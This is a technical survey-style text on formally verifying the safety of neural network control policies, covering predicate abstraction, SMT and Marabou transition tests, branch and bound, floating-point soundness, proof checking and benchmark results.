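The network's input is the sensor image, not the robot's position, so a proof has to describe how the image depends on the position. For each beam, the image contains the horizontal and vertical displacement from the robot to the point where the beam hits a surface. Suppose the robot is at (p, q) and a beam points right, towards a wall at x = 10. The displacement is (10 − p, 0), which is an affine function of the position, meaning a linear function plus a constant. If a box stands in front of the wall, with its left side at x = 6 and its top at height 3, then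 from a position to the left of the box and below height 3, the beam hits the box and the displacement is (6 − p, 0). Just above height 3, the beam passes over the box and hits the wall, so the measured distance jumps by 4. The two cases therefore need different affine functions.

### Dividing the workspace

Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace into regions where each beam hits the same edge from every position. They prove that the whole image is an affine function of the robot's position within each region. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), a paper on a robotic car, describes this idea as particularly relevant to such vehicles because it makes LiDAR easier to model.

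From each corner of the obstacles and the workspace, the algorithm draws one line for every beam, in the direction opposite to that beam, until the line hits something. In the example, the line for the rightward beam starts at the top left corner of the box and runs left at height 3, where the measured distance jumps. These lines and the edges of the obstacles divide the workspace into convex regions. A standard method from computational geometry finds where the lines cross without comparing every pair.

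This stage is fast. With 8 corners and 8 beams, the workspace had 111 regions, and the computation took 0.015 seconds. With 12 corners and 298 beams, more than the about 270 of a real scanner, the workspace had 142,487 regions, and the computation took 87 seconds.

The algorithm divides the range of any other state variable, such as velocity, into equal intervals. An abstract state consists of a region and one interval for each of these variables. The region borders serve as predicates, but they follow from the walls and the sensor, so nobody has to choose them.

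### A query for each pair of regions

The algorithm begins with a graph in which every abstract state leads to every other, and removes the transitions that it can prove impossible. For abstract states S and T, a solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints together:

- the current state x lies in S
- the sensor image is the affine function of position that belongs to the region of S
- the network turns this image into the control input u
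- the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu
- x′ lies in T

If no such values exist, the robot cannot move from S to T in one step, and the algorithm deletes the transition. This is the query that predicate abstraction uses for an operator, with the network and the sensor image added.

The solver divides the work between two programs. One proposes a case for every ReLU without using the weights, the image or the robot's motion. The other checks whether the linear constraints for these cases have a solution. If not, it returns a small set of constraints that contradict each other, and the first program avoids that conflict in all later proposals. A conflict that involves the cases of only two neurons rules out a quarter of all combinations.

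Many conflicts depend only on the robot's starting region. Sun and colleagues collect these in advance by leaving out the robot's motion and the target T, and reuse them in every query that starts there. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations of cases were possible in the region they examined.

The algorithm also saves queries by grouping targets. Using only a few of the beams gives a coarser division, in which each large region contains many small ones. If the robot cannot get from S to a large region in one step, it cannot get to any of the small regions inside, so one query replaces many. Otherwise, the algorithm checks the small regions one by one.

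### Searching backward from the obstacles

Once the graph is complete, the algorithm marks as unsafe every abstract state that overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the workspace. It then marks every state with a transition to a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The search always ends because there are finitely many abstract states. Sun and colleagues proved that a robot that starts in an unmarked state is safe for any number of steps, which no formula for a fixed number of steps can establish.

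The graph is an over-approximation, so the algorithm may mark a region as unsafe even if no run from it ends in a collision. The set of safe starts it returns is correct but may be incomplete, and the algorithm has no refinement loop to enlarge it.

### Run times and network sizes

The experiments ran on a laptop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the time to collect the conflicts for one region, and the time for one transition query with and without them:

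| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible combinations in the region | Collecting conflicts | Query with conflicts | Query without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s | 7.2 s | over 1 hour |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | 16 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 293 s | 11 s | over 1 hour |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 3.5 hours | 194 s | over 1 hour |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 s | 0.4 s | 389 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 3.5 hours | 59 s | over 1 hour |

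The number of layers affected the running time more than the number of neurons did. With 102 neurons, collecting the conflicts took seven times as long for two hidden layers as for one, although the number of possible combinations was similar. A network with 702 neurons in a single layer took 2.4 hours, less time than a network with 62 neurons in three layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in early layers ruling out more combinations than conflicts in late layers. The time also varied by region, from 54 to 216 seconds across eight regions for one network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons each.

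Sun and colleagues timed each stage separately and did not report a complete verification. Their timings suggest that verifying that network in the smallest workspace would take roughly 13 hours. The 111 regions form about 12,000 pairs, and at the measured 2.6 seconds per query, checking them all would take about nine hours. Collecting the conflicts for every region would add about four hours. Adding two velocities to the state, each divided into ten intervals, would multiply the number of abstract states by 100 and the number of pairs by 10,000, so checking the pairs would take about ten years. Grouping the targets would reduce this time, but Sun and colleagues did not measure by how much.

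### Discrete actions and non-determinism

The policy for the truck with 15 packages, from the benchmarks of Vinzent and colleagues, picks a label from a list, whereas the robot's network outputs a control input that is used directly in a single linear rule. A query about the truck must therefore require that the chosen label has the highest output, and it must include the guard and update of an operator with that label. If several operators share the label, each needs its own query.

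The truck problem also has no walls from which to derive the regions, so someone has to choose the predicates. Even 20 predicates can give far too many pairs of abstract states to query one by one.

Non-determinism also makes unrolling harder, because every step of the formula then includes a choice among outcomes as well as the cases of the network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved that for ReLU controllers in their model of such environments, no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches a given set of states. They therefore checked only properties over a limited number of steps, which can reveal faults that appear early in a run. For the truck, whose variables are bounded whole numbers, a proof that covers runs of any length is still possible in principle, but it needs a transition test that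 can handle whole numbers, guards and a choice among labels, and is fast enough to repeat many thousands of times.

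## Testing one abstract transition under a neural policy, 2021 to 2022

Vinzent and colleagues developed a test with these abilities in two stages. In the 2021 version, every action had exactly one outcome. The 2022 version allowed non-determinism by letting several operators share a label. In both versions, an abstract transition exists only if the source abstract state contains a concrete state where the policy picks the action and the action can lead to the target abstract state.

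### Policy predicate abstraction

Let π(s) be the label that the policy picks in state s. The policy predicate abstraction, or PPA, is a graph whose nodes are the abstract states for a given list of predicates. It has a transition with label l from abstract state A to abstract state B exactly if some operator with label l and some concrete state s meet four conditions:

- s belongs to A
- the operator's guard holds in s
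- the operator's update turns s into a state that belongs to B
- π(s) = l

The first three conditions define the ordinary abstract graph from the work on programs. The fourth can only remove transitions, so the PPA is part of that graph.

The PPA is still an over-approximation of the system under the policy, because every step of a run meets all four conditions. Vinzent and colleagues count an abstract state as a start state if at least one of its concrete states satisfies the start condition, and as unsafe if at least one satisfies the unsafe condition. If the graph has no path from an abstract start state to an abstract unsafe state, the policy is safe.

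A poor choice of predicates can cause a false alarm before the system takes a step. If x ≥ 3 is the only predicate, the toy system's start state (5, 2) and unsafe state (3, 5) belong to the same abstract state.

The models may also contain operators for environment moves, which the policy does not control. The fourth condition does not apply to these operators.

### The network as a set of constraints

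The transition test takes an abstract state A, an operator and an abstract state B, and determines whether a state s with the four properties exists. Vinzent and colleagues use the formula from ordinary predicate abstraction for the first three properties. They add an encoding of the whole network, neuron by neuron, to that formula for the fourth.

Number the layers from 1 (input) to d (output). For neuron j in layer i, let z(i, j) be its weighted sum and a(i, j) the value it passes on. The weights w and the constants c are fixed numbers from training. If m is the output neuron of the operator's label, the constraints are:

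- a(1, j) = the state variable that belongs to input neuron j
- z(i, j) = Σₖ w(i, j, k) · a(i − 1, k) + c(i, j) for each hidden neuron
- a(i, j) = z(i, j) if z(i, j) ≥ 0, and a(i, j) = 0 otherwise, for each hidden neuron
- a(d, j) = Σₖ w(d, j, k) · a(d − 1, k) + c(d, j) for each output neuron
- a(d, m) > a(d, k) for every output neuron k other than m

The state variables are whole numbers, but the neuron values are real numbers because the weights are fractions. The solver therefore has to handle both at once.

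Most of the formula describes the network. In the racetrack benchmark, the policy chooses the acceleration of a car driving on a grid. The 2021 policies for this benchmark have four inputs, for position and velocity, and nine outputs. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, such a network adds 4,928 weights and 128 ReLU choices to every test. This part stays the same from one test to the next, and only a handful of other constraints change.

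### The toy system with its network

The toy network has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x − y). The output for dec is h, and the output for wait is 0.5. With the single predicate x ≥ y, the test for a dec transition from x ≥ y to x < y joins these constraints:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 5
- x ≥ y (the source)
- x ≥ 1 (the guard)
- x′ = x − 1 and y′ = y (the update)
- x′ < y′ (the target)
- h = x − y if x − y ≥ 0, and h = 0 otherwise
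- h > 0.5

Without the last two lines, x = y = 1 is a solution. With them, the network requires x − y > 0.5, while the update and the target require x − y < 1. No two whole numbers differ by between 0.5 and 1, so the solver returns "unsat". The table compares the ordinary graph with the PPA and gives a witness (x, y) for each transition that exists. Transitions not listed in the table are absent from both graphs.

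| From | Action | To | Witness without the network | Witness with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | dec | x ≥ y | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| x ≥ y | dec | x < y | (1, 1) | none |
| x < y | dec | x < y | (1, 2) | none |
| x ≥ y | wait | x ≥ y | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| x < y | wait | x < y | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Every start state has x = 5 and therefore x ≥ y, and every unsafe state has x < y. The PPA has no transition between the two abstract states, so one predicate is enough to prove the policy safe.

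### Ties between two labels

The last constraint of the encoding uses ">", so the chosen label's output must be strictly greater than every other label's. The policy picks a label with the highest output, but its definition in the technical report of Vinzent and colleagues has no rule for ties. When two labels tie for the highest output in a state, no label passes the test, so the state contributes no transition to the graph, even though a running policy would still have to pick a label.

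Suppose the toy network outputs 0 for wait instead of 0.5. Both outputs are then 0 whenever x ≤ y. If the program that runs the policy resolves ties in favour of dec, a run from (5, 2) goes down to x = 2, where the outputs tie, and then to x = 1, which is unsafe. The transition test with ">" requires h > 0 for dec, and hence x ≥ y + 1, so it rules out any dec step from x ≥ y to x < y. Verification would therefore wrongly report the policy as safe.

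Trained weights seldom produce exact ties, but a proof should still cover them. Using "≥" instead of ">" does this by letting a tied state pass the test for every label that shares the highest output, which may add transitions but cannot lose one. If the tie rule is known, the formula can encode it exactly. For example, if the program returns the first of several tied labels, the chosen label's output must be greater than those of earlier labels and at least equal to those of later ones.

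### Cheaper tests with fewer constraints

Dropping constraints from a formula can add solutions but never removes any. If a smaller formula already has no solution, the full transition test has none either, and there is no need to run it. Vinzent and colleagues use four smaller tests of this kind:

| Test | Constraints it keeps | What "no solution" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Transition test without the network | source, guard, update, target | this one transition |
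| Selection test | source, network | every transition from the source with this label |
| Applicability test | source, guard | every transition from the source by this operator |
| Applicability test with the policy | source, guard, network | every transition from the source by this operator |

Without the network, the transition test is the ordinary query of predicate abstraction and takes little time. In the toy system, it shows that dec never leads from x < y to x ≥ y.

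The selection test checks whether the policy picks the label anywhere in the source abstract state. In the toy system, the network never picks dec when x < y, so a single query rules out dec transitions from that state to both abstract states. The saving grows quickly with the number of predicates. With 20 predicates there can be up to about a million target states, and one failed selection test rules out transitions to all of them for every operator with that label.

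The two applicability tests concern the guard. The combined test, which includes the policy, is stricter because a single state must both satisfy the guard and make the policy pick the label. If the guard of dec were x ≤ y, then in the abstract state x ≥ y the guard would hold at (2, 2) and the policy would pick dec at (3, 2), so the plain applicability test and the selection test would both succeed. Only the combined test would detect that no state has both properties. On the racetrack, every label has a single operator without a guard, so the combined test is the same as the selection test.

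Two of the four tests still contain the network and can take a long time, so they are worth running only if they fail often enough to save more work than they add.

### Treating whole numbers as real numbers

Continuous relaxation also makes a test easier, by letting integer state variables take any real value within their bounds. Every solution of the exact test also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed test has no solution, the transition does not exist.

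The relaxation allows the use of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou accepts a ReLU network and a conjunction of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The source and the guard are constraints on the inputs. The target concerns the next state, but each next value is a linear expression in the current ones, so the target also becomes a constraint on the inputs. For dec, x′ < y′ becomes x − 1 < y.

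Predicates that contain an equation are harder to fit into this format because their negation needs an "or". For example, the negation of x = 3 is "x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 4". In the 2021 version, Vinzent and colleagues allowed only inequalities as predicates, since the negation of an inequality is a single inequality.

In the toy system, the relaxed test for dec from x ≥ y to x < y has a solution, x = 1.7 and y = 1. The hidden neuron then outputs 0.7, which exceeds 0.5, and the next state is x = 0.7 and y = 1. A tool could accept this solution and add the transition to the graph. The graph would still be an over-approximation, but it would contain a path to the unsafe states, so the safety proof would fail because of a state that does not exist.

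Relaxing the test and removing the network from it lose different information. In their 2021 racetrack experiments, Vinzent and colleagues found transitions that the relaxed test with the network allowed but the whole-number test without the network ruled out. Running both tests can therefore rule out more transitions than running either alone.

### Branch and bound

If the relaxed solution consists of whole numbers, it also solves the exact test. Otherwise, the tool can either give the exact test to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, or keep calling Marabou in a branch-and-bound search. This search picks a variable with a fractional value α and splits the problem in two. In one part the variable must be at most α rounded down, and in the other it must be at least α rounded up. The split excludes α without excluding any whole number. The search ends when it finds a whole-number solution or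 shows that no part contains one.

In the toy system, the first solution is (1.7, 1), so the search splits on x. The lower part has x ≤ 1 and the upper part x ≥ 2. Since the guard requires x ≥ 1, x must be exactly 1 in the lower part. The table lists every region in which the relaxed test still has a solution, with one possible solution for each:

| Range of x | Range of y | Relaxed solution | Lower part | Upper part |
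|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 | (1.7, 1) | x ≤ 1: solution | x ≥ 2: solution |
| 1 | 0 to 5 | (1, 0.3) | y ≤ 0: none | y ≥ 1: none |
| 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 | (2, 1.3) | y ≤ 1: none | y ≥ 2: solution |
| 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | (2.7, 2) | x ≤ 2: none | x ≥ 3: solution |
| 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 | (3, 2.3) | y ≤ 2: none | y ≥ 3: solution |
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | (3.7, 3) | x ≤ 3: none | x ≥ 4: solution |
| 4 to 5 | 3 to 5 | (4, 3.3) | y ≤ 3: none | y ≥ 4: solution |
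| 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | (4.7, 4) | x ≤ 4: none | x ≥ 5: solution |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | (5, 4.3) | y ≤ 4: none | y ≥ 5: none |

After 19 calls, none of the ten remaining parts has a solution, so the transition does not exist. The search always ends, because the variables have bounds and each split leaves fewer whole numbers in each part. The search doesn't need to split on the next state, because updates use whole-number coefficients and a whole-number state therefore always leads to another.

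Nineteen calls are a lot for a system with 36 states. The search is worthwhile in large systems, where a single relaxed call can rule out millions of states.

The toy example also has a shortcut, which is to write x < y as x ≤ y − 1. The two are equivalent for whole numbers, and Vinzent and colleagues used the second form for negated predicates in 2021. The target then requires x − 1 ≤ y − 1, or x ≤ y, which contradicts x − y > 0.5 even for real numbers, so the first relaxed call returns "unsat" and the other 18 are unnecessary. The shortcut removes only fractional solutions that the predicates allow. If a network selects a label only at points between whole numbers, the search still has to split.

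### Fixing ReLU cases before an exact test

The tool may also use bounds from Marabou to make the exact test easier for Z3. While working on the relaxed test, Marabou computes bounds on each neuron's weighted sum, both from single constraints and by passing symbolic expressions for the bounds through the layers. If the bounds keep a sum on one side of zero, one linear equation can replace the choice between two cases, as in Reluplex.

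The replacement is safe because the bounds hold for every real solution of the relaxed test, and so for every whole-number solution of the exact test. In the toy example, the source requires x ≥ y, so x − y is at least 0 and the neuron is always in its first case. The exact test then contains no ReLU, and Z3 only has to look for whole numbers with 0.5 < x − y < 1.

The bounds tend to be tighter for small abstract states, which confine the network's inputs to a narrow region. A long list of predicates leads to more tests, but each test may therefore leave fewer neurons undecided.

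### Wrong answers from a solver

All of this assumes that the solver's answers are correct. A wrong "sat" adds a transition that the system lacks, which can at worst cause a false alarm. This error is easy to detect by running the network on the state the solver returns. A wrong "unsat" is more serious because it removes a real transition, so the graph is no longer an over-approximation and the search may report that an unsafe policy is safe. One such error is enough to cause this, and a PPA can depend on thousands of "unsat" answers.

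Verifiers can give wrong results, mainly because fast solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) presented a search method that finds inputs for which a verifier's guarantee about a trained network is false, even though that type of verifier should always reach the correct answer. They also showed how to construct networks that lead a second type of verifier to wrong results.

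More recent tests used problems with known answers. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, computed for some networks exactly how far an input can move before the network's decision changes, so the correct answer is "unsat" for any smaller distance and "sat" for any larger one. At 99.9 per cent of the exact distance, several verifiers wrongly returned "sat". Above it, a popular verifier wrongly returned "unsat" because of a bug in how it handled constraints joined by "or", which its developers have since fixed. This bug might not have affected a transition test, which needs only constraints joined by "and" to require that one label wins, but it shows that a widely used verifier can contain such an error unnoticed.

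Tools in the 2026 solver competition also gave wrong results, which Ladner and colleagues counted together with missing counterexamples. By this combined count, five of the thirteen tools had zero, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and Agate, an unfinished early version, had 955. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong result and gain 10 for a correct one. But the correct answers are generally unknown in advance, so the organisers can detect a wrong "unsat" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

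The rules for counterexamples also had to change because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfies its constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise tools that returned "unsat".

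### The network that actually runs

The encoding of Vinzent and colleagues describes a network that computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so a solver's correct answer about the formula can still be wrong about the deployed system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, with 64-bit numbers and rounding towards minus infinity, evaluating from left to right gives 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once.

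To show how much floating-point rounding can matter, Szász and colleagues added hidden neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One of these neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and its output can switch the network to wrong answers. One version of the network was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. All ten missed both the manipulation that depends on precision and the hardest of three manipulations that depend on the order of additions.

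A policy is unlikely to contain such neurons by accident. For an ordinary policy, the likely problem is a state in which two labels have almost the same output, so that rounding determines which one is selected. This is a slightly broader version of the problem of ties, and a similar remedy would help. If rounding can change the difference between two outputs by at most ε, the test can require a(d, m) ≥ a(d, k) − ε. It then covers every label that might be selected after rounding, but also allows some extra transitions. Someone still has to establish ε for the hardware and software in use.

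### Proofs that a checker can verify

Requiring a proof for every "unsat" result guards against solver errors, because only the proof checker, which is much simpler than the solver, then has to be correct. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could do this.

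The basis is Farkas' lemma, by which linear constraints that have no real solution can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction. In the shorter form of the toy test, the target requires x ≤ y, or y − x ≥ 0, and the network requires h > 0.5. In the hidden neuron's first case, h = x − y, so the network's condition becomes x − y > 0.5. Adding the two inequalities, each with the multiplier 1, gives 0 > 0.5. The checker only has to multiply and add. In the neuron's second case, h = 0, which directly contradicts h > 0.5.

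Marabou works with equations and bounds. If V is the list of variables, A the table of coefficients, and l and u the lower and upper bounds, the constraints are A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u. The proof is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, such that

wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The equations force the same expression to equal 0, so no V can satisfy all the constraints. Computing the expression's upper bound with Reluplex's formula for weighted sums is enough to check the inequality.

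For a network, the proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a neuron into its two cases. Each leaf contains the multipliers for one combination of cases. The checker confirms that every branching covers both cases of a neuron and that every leaf leads to a contradiction. Marabou may tighten the bounds thousands of times during a search, and storing a reason for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, which justify its current lower and upper bounds. A few bounds follow from the ReLU function rather than the linear equations. The proof records these as separate steps, and the checker compares them with a fixed list of permitted rules.

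Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of them and produced proofs with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, from the proofs for 16 questions. The solver cvc5 then confirmed each rejected leaf as unsatisfiable in less than 20 seconds, so the checks found no wrong answers, although some proofs were flawed. Producing proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

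The proofs did not cover the simplification that Marabou performs on each problem before the search starts, so an error at that stage would go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off some of the methods that Marabou normally uses to tighten bounds. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version of the solver, proof production still worked with only some of the solver's features.

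### Trust in the checker and the size of proofs

When a solver produces proofs, users need to trust the checker instead of the solver. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that checks the same proof trees. It is written in Imandra, a language that also lets the checker's developers prove theorems about it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) addresses rounding with proofs made of rational numbers, which a program can add and multiply exactly.

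*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same principle to solvers such as α,β-CROWN. It describes neural networks in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, and treats outside solvers as untrusted. A small checker compares the bounds and certificates they supply with the formal description of the network. TorchLean also separates the model of rounding used in proofs from an executable version of floating-point arithmetic, so that the step from the ideal network to the real one is explicit.

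The other difficulty is size, because a proof tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). No known proof format avoids this in general. Isac and colleagues explain that a format with short proofs for every "unsat" would settle an open problem by showing that NP equals coNP. In practice, many proofs contain unnecessary steps, which the algorithms in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) remove. The best of these algorithms made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. The annual competition does not yet require proofs of "unsat", but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

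Vinzent and colleagues' tool relies on the answers of Marabou and Z3 without such proofs, but its structure would suit them. When a branch-and-bound search finds no solution, its search tree and a Marabou proof for each part without a solution together form a proof for the exact test. The tree's splits on whole numbers are trivial to check. The 19 calls for the toy transition would need ten Marabou proofs, or one with the shorter form of the target. The faster tests would help too, because one proof that the policy never picks a label in an abstract state justifies leaving out every transition from that state with that label, however many targets there are.

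## The forward search and its first results, 2022

A transition test determines whether a step from one abstract state to another is possible. To prove a policy safe, Vinzent and colleagues run many such tests in a forward search, which begins with the abstract states that contain a start state and adds successors until it finds no new ones. A complete graph of all abstract states could answer questions about any start condition, but it would be much larger, and building only the reachable part turned out to be crucial in practice.

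### Expanding an abstract state

The search keeps a list of abstract states that it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding an abstract state A works as follows:

1. Take each action label in turn. Skip the label if a selection test shows that the policy never picks it in A.
2. Take each operator with that label. Skip the operator if an applicability test shows that A contains no state where its guard holds and the policy picks the label.
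3. For each predicate, check with a small query whether A and the operator already determine its truth value after the step. Fix the values that they determine.
4. Go through the possible values of the remaining predicates by backtracking. Pick a predicate without a value, try "true" and later "false", and after each choice fix all the values that follow from it.
5. Once every predicate has a value, the result is a candidate successor B. Run the transition test without the network, then the relaxed test with the network, then the exact test, and drop B at the first "unsat". If all three succeed, add the transition to the graph, and put B on the list if it is new.

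Only the exact test in the last step is required. The earlier steps are there to avoid running it, so those that take little computation come first.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because the model doesn't directly give the successors of an abstract state. The update gives the next state for a single concrete state, but an abstract state can contain millions of concrete states, whose successors may lie in different abstract states. With n predicates, there are therefore 2ⁿ candidate successors. Each predicate value that the tool can fix halves the number of remaining candidates.

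Before the search, the tool works out which truth values follow from others. For example, if x ≥ 5 is true, then so is x ≥ 3. This helps most when all predicates compare a variable with a constant. A variable with ten possible values has nine useful thresholds, which give 512 combinations of true and false. Only ten of these combinations are consistent, and the backtracking visits only those.

Graf and Saidi also checked predicates one at a time in 1997, but they accepted every combination of the values their prover did not rule out. The 2022 search tests each of these combinations, so it keeps the connections between predicates and computes the exact graph.

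The tool finds the abstract start states by the same kind of backtracking. It keeps each combination of truth values for which the solver finds a concrete state that satisfies the start condition.

### The search on the toy system

With the predicates x ≥ y, x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 5, the toy system has eight combinations of truth values, and five of them contain at least one state. The start condition x = 5 makes all three predicates true, so there is one abstract start state. The search then proceeds like this:

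| Abstract state | Action | Values fixed in advance | Candidates | Successors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | dec | x ≥ 3 true, x ≥ 5 false | 2 | x is 3 or 4, x ≥ y |
| x = 5 | wait | all three | 1 | itself |
| x is 3 or 4, x ≥ y | dec | x ≥ 5 false | 4 | itself; x ≤ 2, x ≥ y |
| x is 3 or 4, x ≥ y | wait | all three | 1 | itself |
| x ≤ 2, x ≥ y | dec | x ≥ 3 false, x ≥ 5 false | 2 | itself |
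| x ≤ 2, x ≥ y | wait | all three | 1 | itself |

Three abstract states, two operators and eight possible targets would give 48 transition tests. Fixing values in advance leaves 11 candidates, all of which pass the test without the network. For instance, dec could lead from (5, 5) to (4, 5), where x < y. The test with the network rejects the four candidates in which x drops below y, and the other seven become transitions. The search ends after three abstract states, all with x ≥ y, so none contains an unsafe state.

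### Why the result holds for runs of any length

The safety proof depends on the claim that the search reaches every abstract state that a concrete run passes through. For any run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ under the policy, let Aᵢ be the abstract state that contains sᵢ. Induction on i shows that the search reaches every Aᵢ.

The first state, s₀, satisfies the start condition. A₀ therefore contains a start state, and the search begins with A₀ on its list.

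Now suppose that the search has reached Aᵢ. The run goes from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ by an operator whose guard holds in sᵢ and whose label the policy picks there, and sᵢ₊₁ lies in Aᵢ₊₁. The state sᵢ therefore solves the exact transition test from Aᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁. It also solves the relaxed test and all the smaller tests, because they only drop constraints, so none of them can rule out the transition. The backtracking cannot miss Aᵢ₊₁ either, because it fixes a value in advance only if the value holds after every step that this operator can make from Aᵢ, including the step to sᵢ₊₁. The search therefore reaches Aᵢ₊₁.

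If sₙ were unsafe, the search would have reached an abstract state that contains an unsafe state. So if the search reaches no such abstract state, runs of every length are safe, because the argument holds for every n. The search always ends, since k predicates define at most 2ᵏ abstract states.

Together, the reached abstract states also form a condition that every step of the system preserves. In the toy search, this condition is x ≥ y, the same one used to prove the system safe by hand.

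The proof assumes that the solver never wrongly returns "unsat" and that the formula allows every label the policy might pick, including when labels tie. It does not depend on how the policy works inside. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues used the same search for policies made of decision trees and noted that the search remains correct as long as the solver for the transition tests is correct.

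### What follows from each outcome

If the search reaches no unsafe abstract state, the policy is safe. If it reaches one, the result is inconclusive because the path may be spurious.

The search continues after it reaches an unsafe abstract state, because a path to that state casts doubt only on the abstract start state where the path begins, and the finished graph may still prove others safe. An abstract start state is safe if no path leads from it to an unsafe abstract state, and so is every concrete start state it contains.

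Suppose y ≥ 1 is the only predicate for the toy system. One abstract start state then contains the start state (5, 0), and the other contains the remaining five. Neither action changes y, so no transition connects the two. The abstract state with y = 0 contains no unsafe state, which proves (5, 0) safe. The abstract state with y ≥ 1 contains unsafe states such as (0, 1), so the search cannot determine whether the other five start states are safe, although they are.

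A user can also leave out the exact test and rely on the relaxed one. A "safe" verdict is still correct, and the only risk is that an extra transition prevents a proof. In their 2021 study of Racetrack, Vinzent and colleagues found that this risk was small because the relaxed search produced almost the same graph as the exact one. The graphs differed visibly only for the smallest network and a short list of predicates.

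A policy can be verified as safe and still fail at its task. If it picks an action whose guard does not hold, the run stops and can no longer become unsafe. Developers often avoid such stops by letting the policy choose only among applicable actions, but the method could not handle this restriction until Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) extended it in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*.

### Four benchmarks

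No standard benchmarks existed for this kind of verification in 2022, so Vinzent and colleagues adapted four well-known planning problems and trained policies for them:

| Benchmark | Task | Start states | Unsafe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | steer a car across a grid of 35 by 12 squares | 1,000 chosen at random | the car has hit a wall |
| Blocksworld | restack 6 or 8 blocks | 202 or 4,139 | all blocks are on the table |
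| 8-puzzle | slide eight tiles into order | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain position |
| Transport | carry 15 packages across a bridge | more than 11.7 million | the truck crosses with more than one package |

Moves in the 8-puzzle can fail and increase a counter, as in Blocksworld. Racetrack has no such failures, because if the car's accelerations could fail, they might all fail, and then no policy could keep the car off the walls.

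The Racetrack model also simplifies collision checking, which weakens its safety guarantee. It checks for a collision only on the square where a move ends, so a fast car can pass through a wall without the model registering a crash.

For each problem, Vinzent and colleagues trained networks of all three sizes (16, 32 or 64 neurons per hidden layer) with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from rewards to estimate how good each action is. Reaching the goal earned a positive reward and entering an unsafe state a negative one. Training went badly when there were many actions, because the policies often picked ones that could not be applied. The models therefore use few labels, such as the four directions in the 8-puzzle, with many operators each. Some policies for Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle use the failure counters and others ignore them. Policies that use the counters are more natural,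 but some were too hard to verify.

The predicates all had the form v ≥ c, where v is a state variable and c a constant. Vinzent and colleagues chose them by hand and added them in a fixed order, halving the range of a variable, then halving each half, and so on. With the longest list, each abstract state contained a single concrete state. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, the thresholds for the failure counters came last because the counters matter least for safety. In Transport, the thresholds for the truck's location came first. Each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

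### Five configurations

The main comparison covered five ways to test a candidate successor. All of them first ran the cheap tests without the network:

| Configuration | Relaxed test | Exact test | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone | none | Z3 | finished in only a few cases |
| Marabou and Z3 | Marabou | Z3 | much better, but still poor |
| Marabou and Z3 with bounds | Marabou | Z3, with ReLU cases fixed by Marabou's bounds | sometimes much faster, for example on Racetrack |
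| Marabou with branch and bound | Marabou | repeated calls to Marabou | fastest exact configuration |
| Marabou alone | Marabou | none | slightly faster, but may add transitions |

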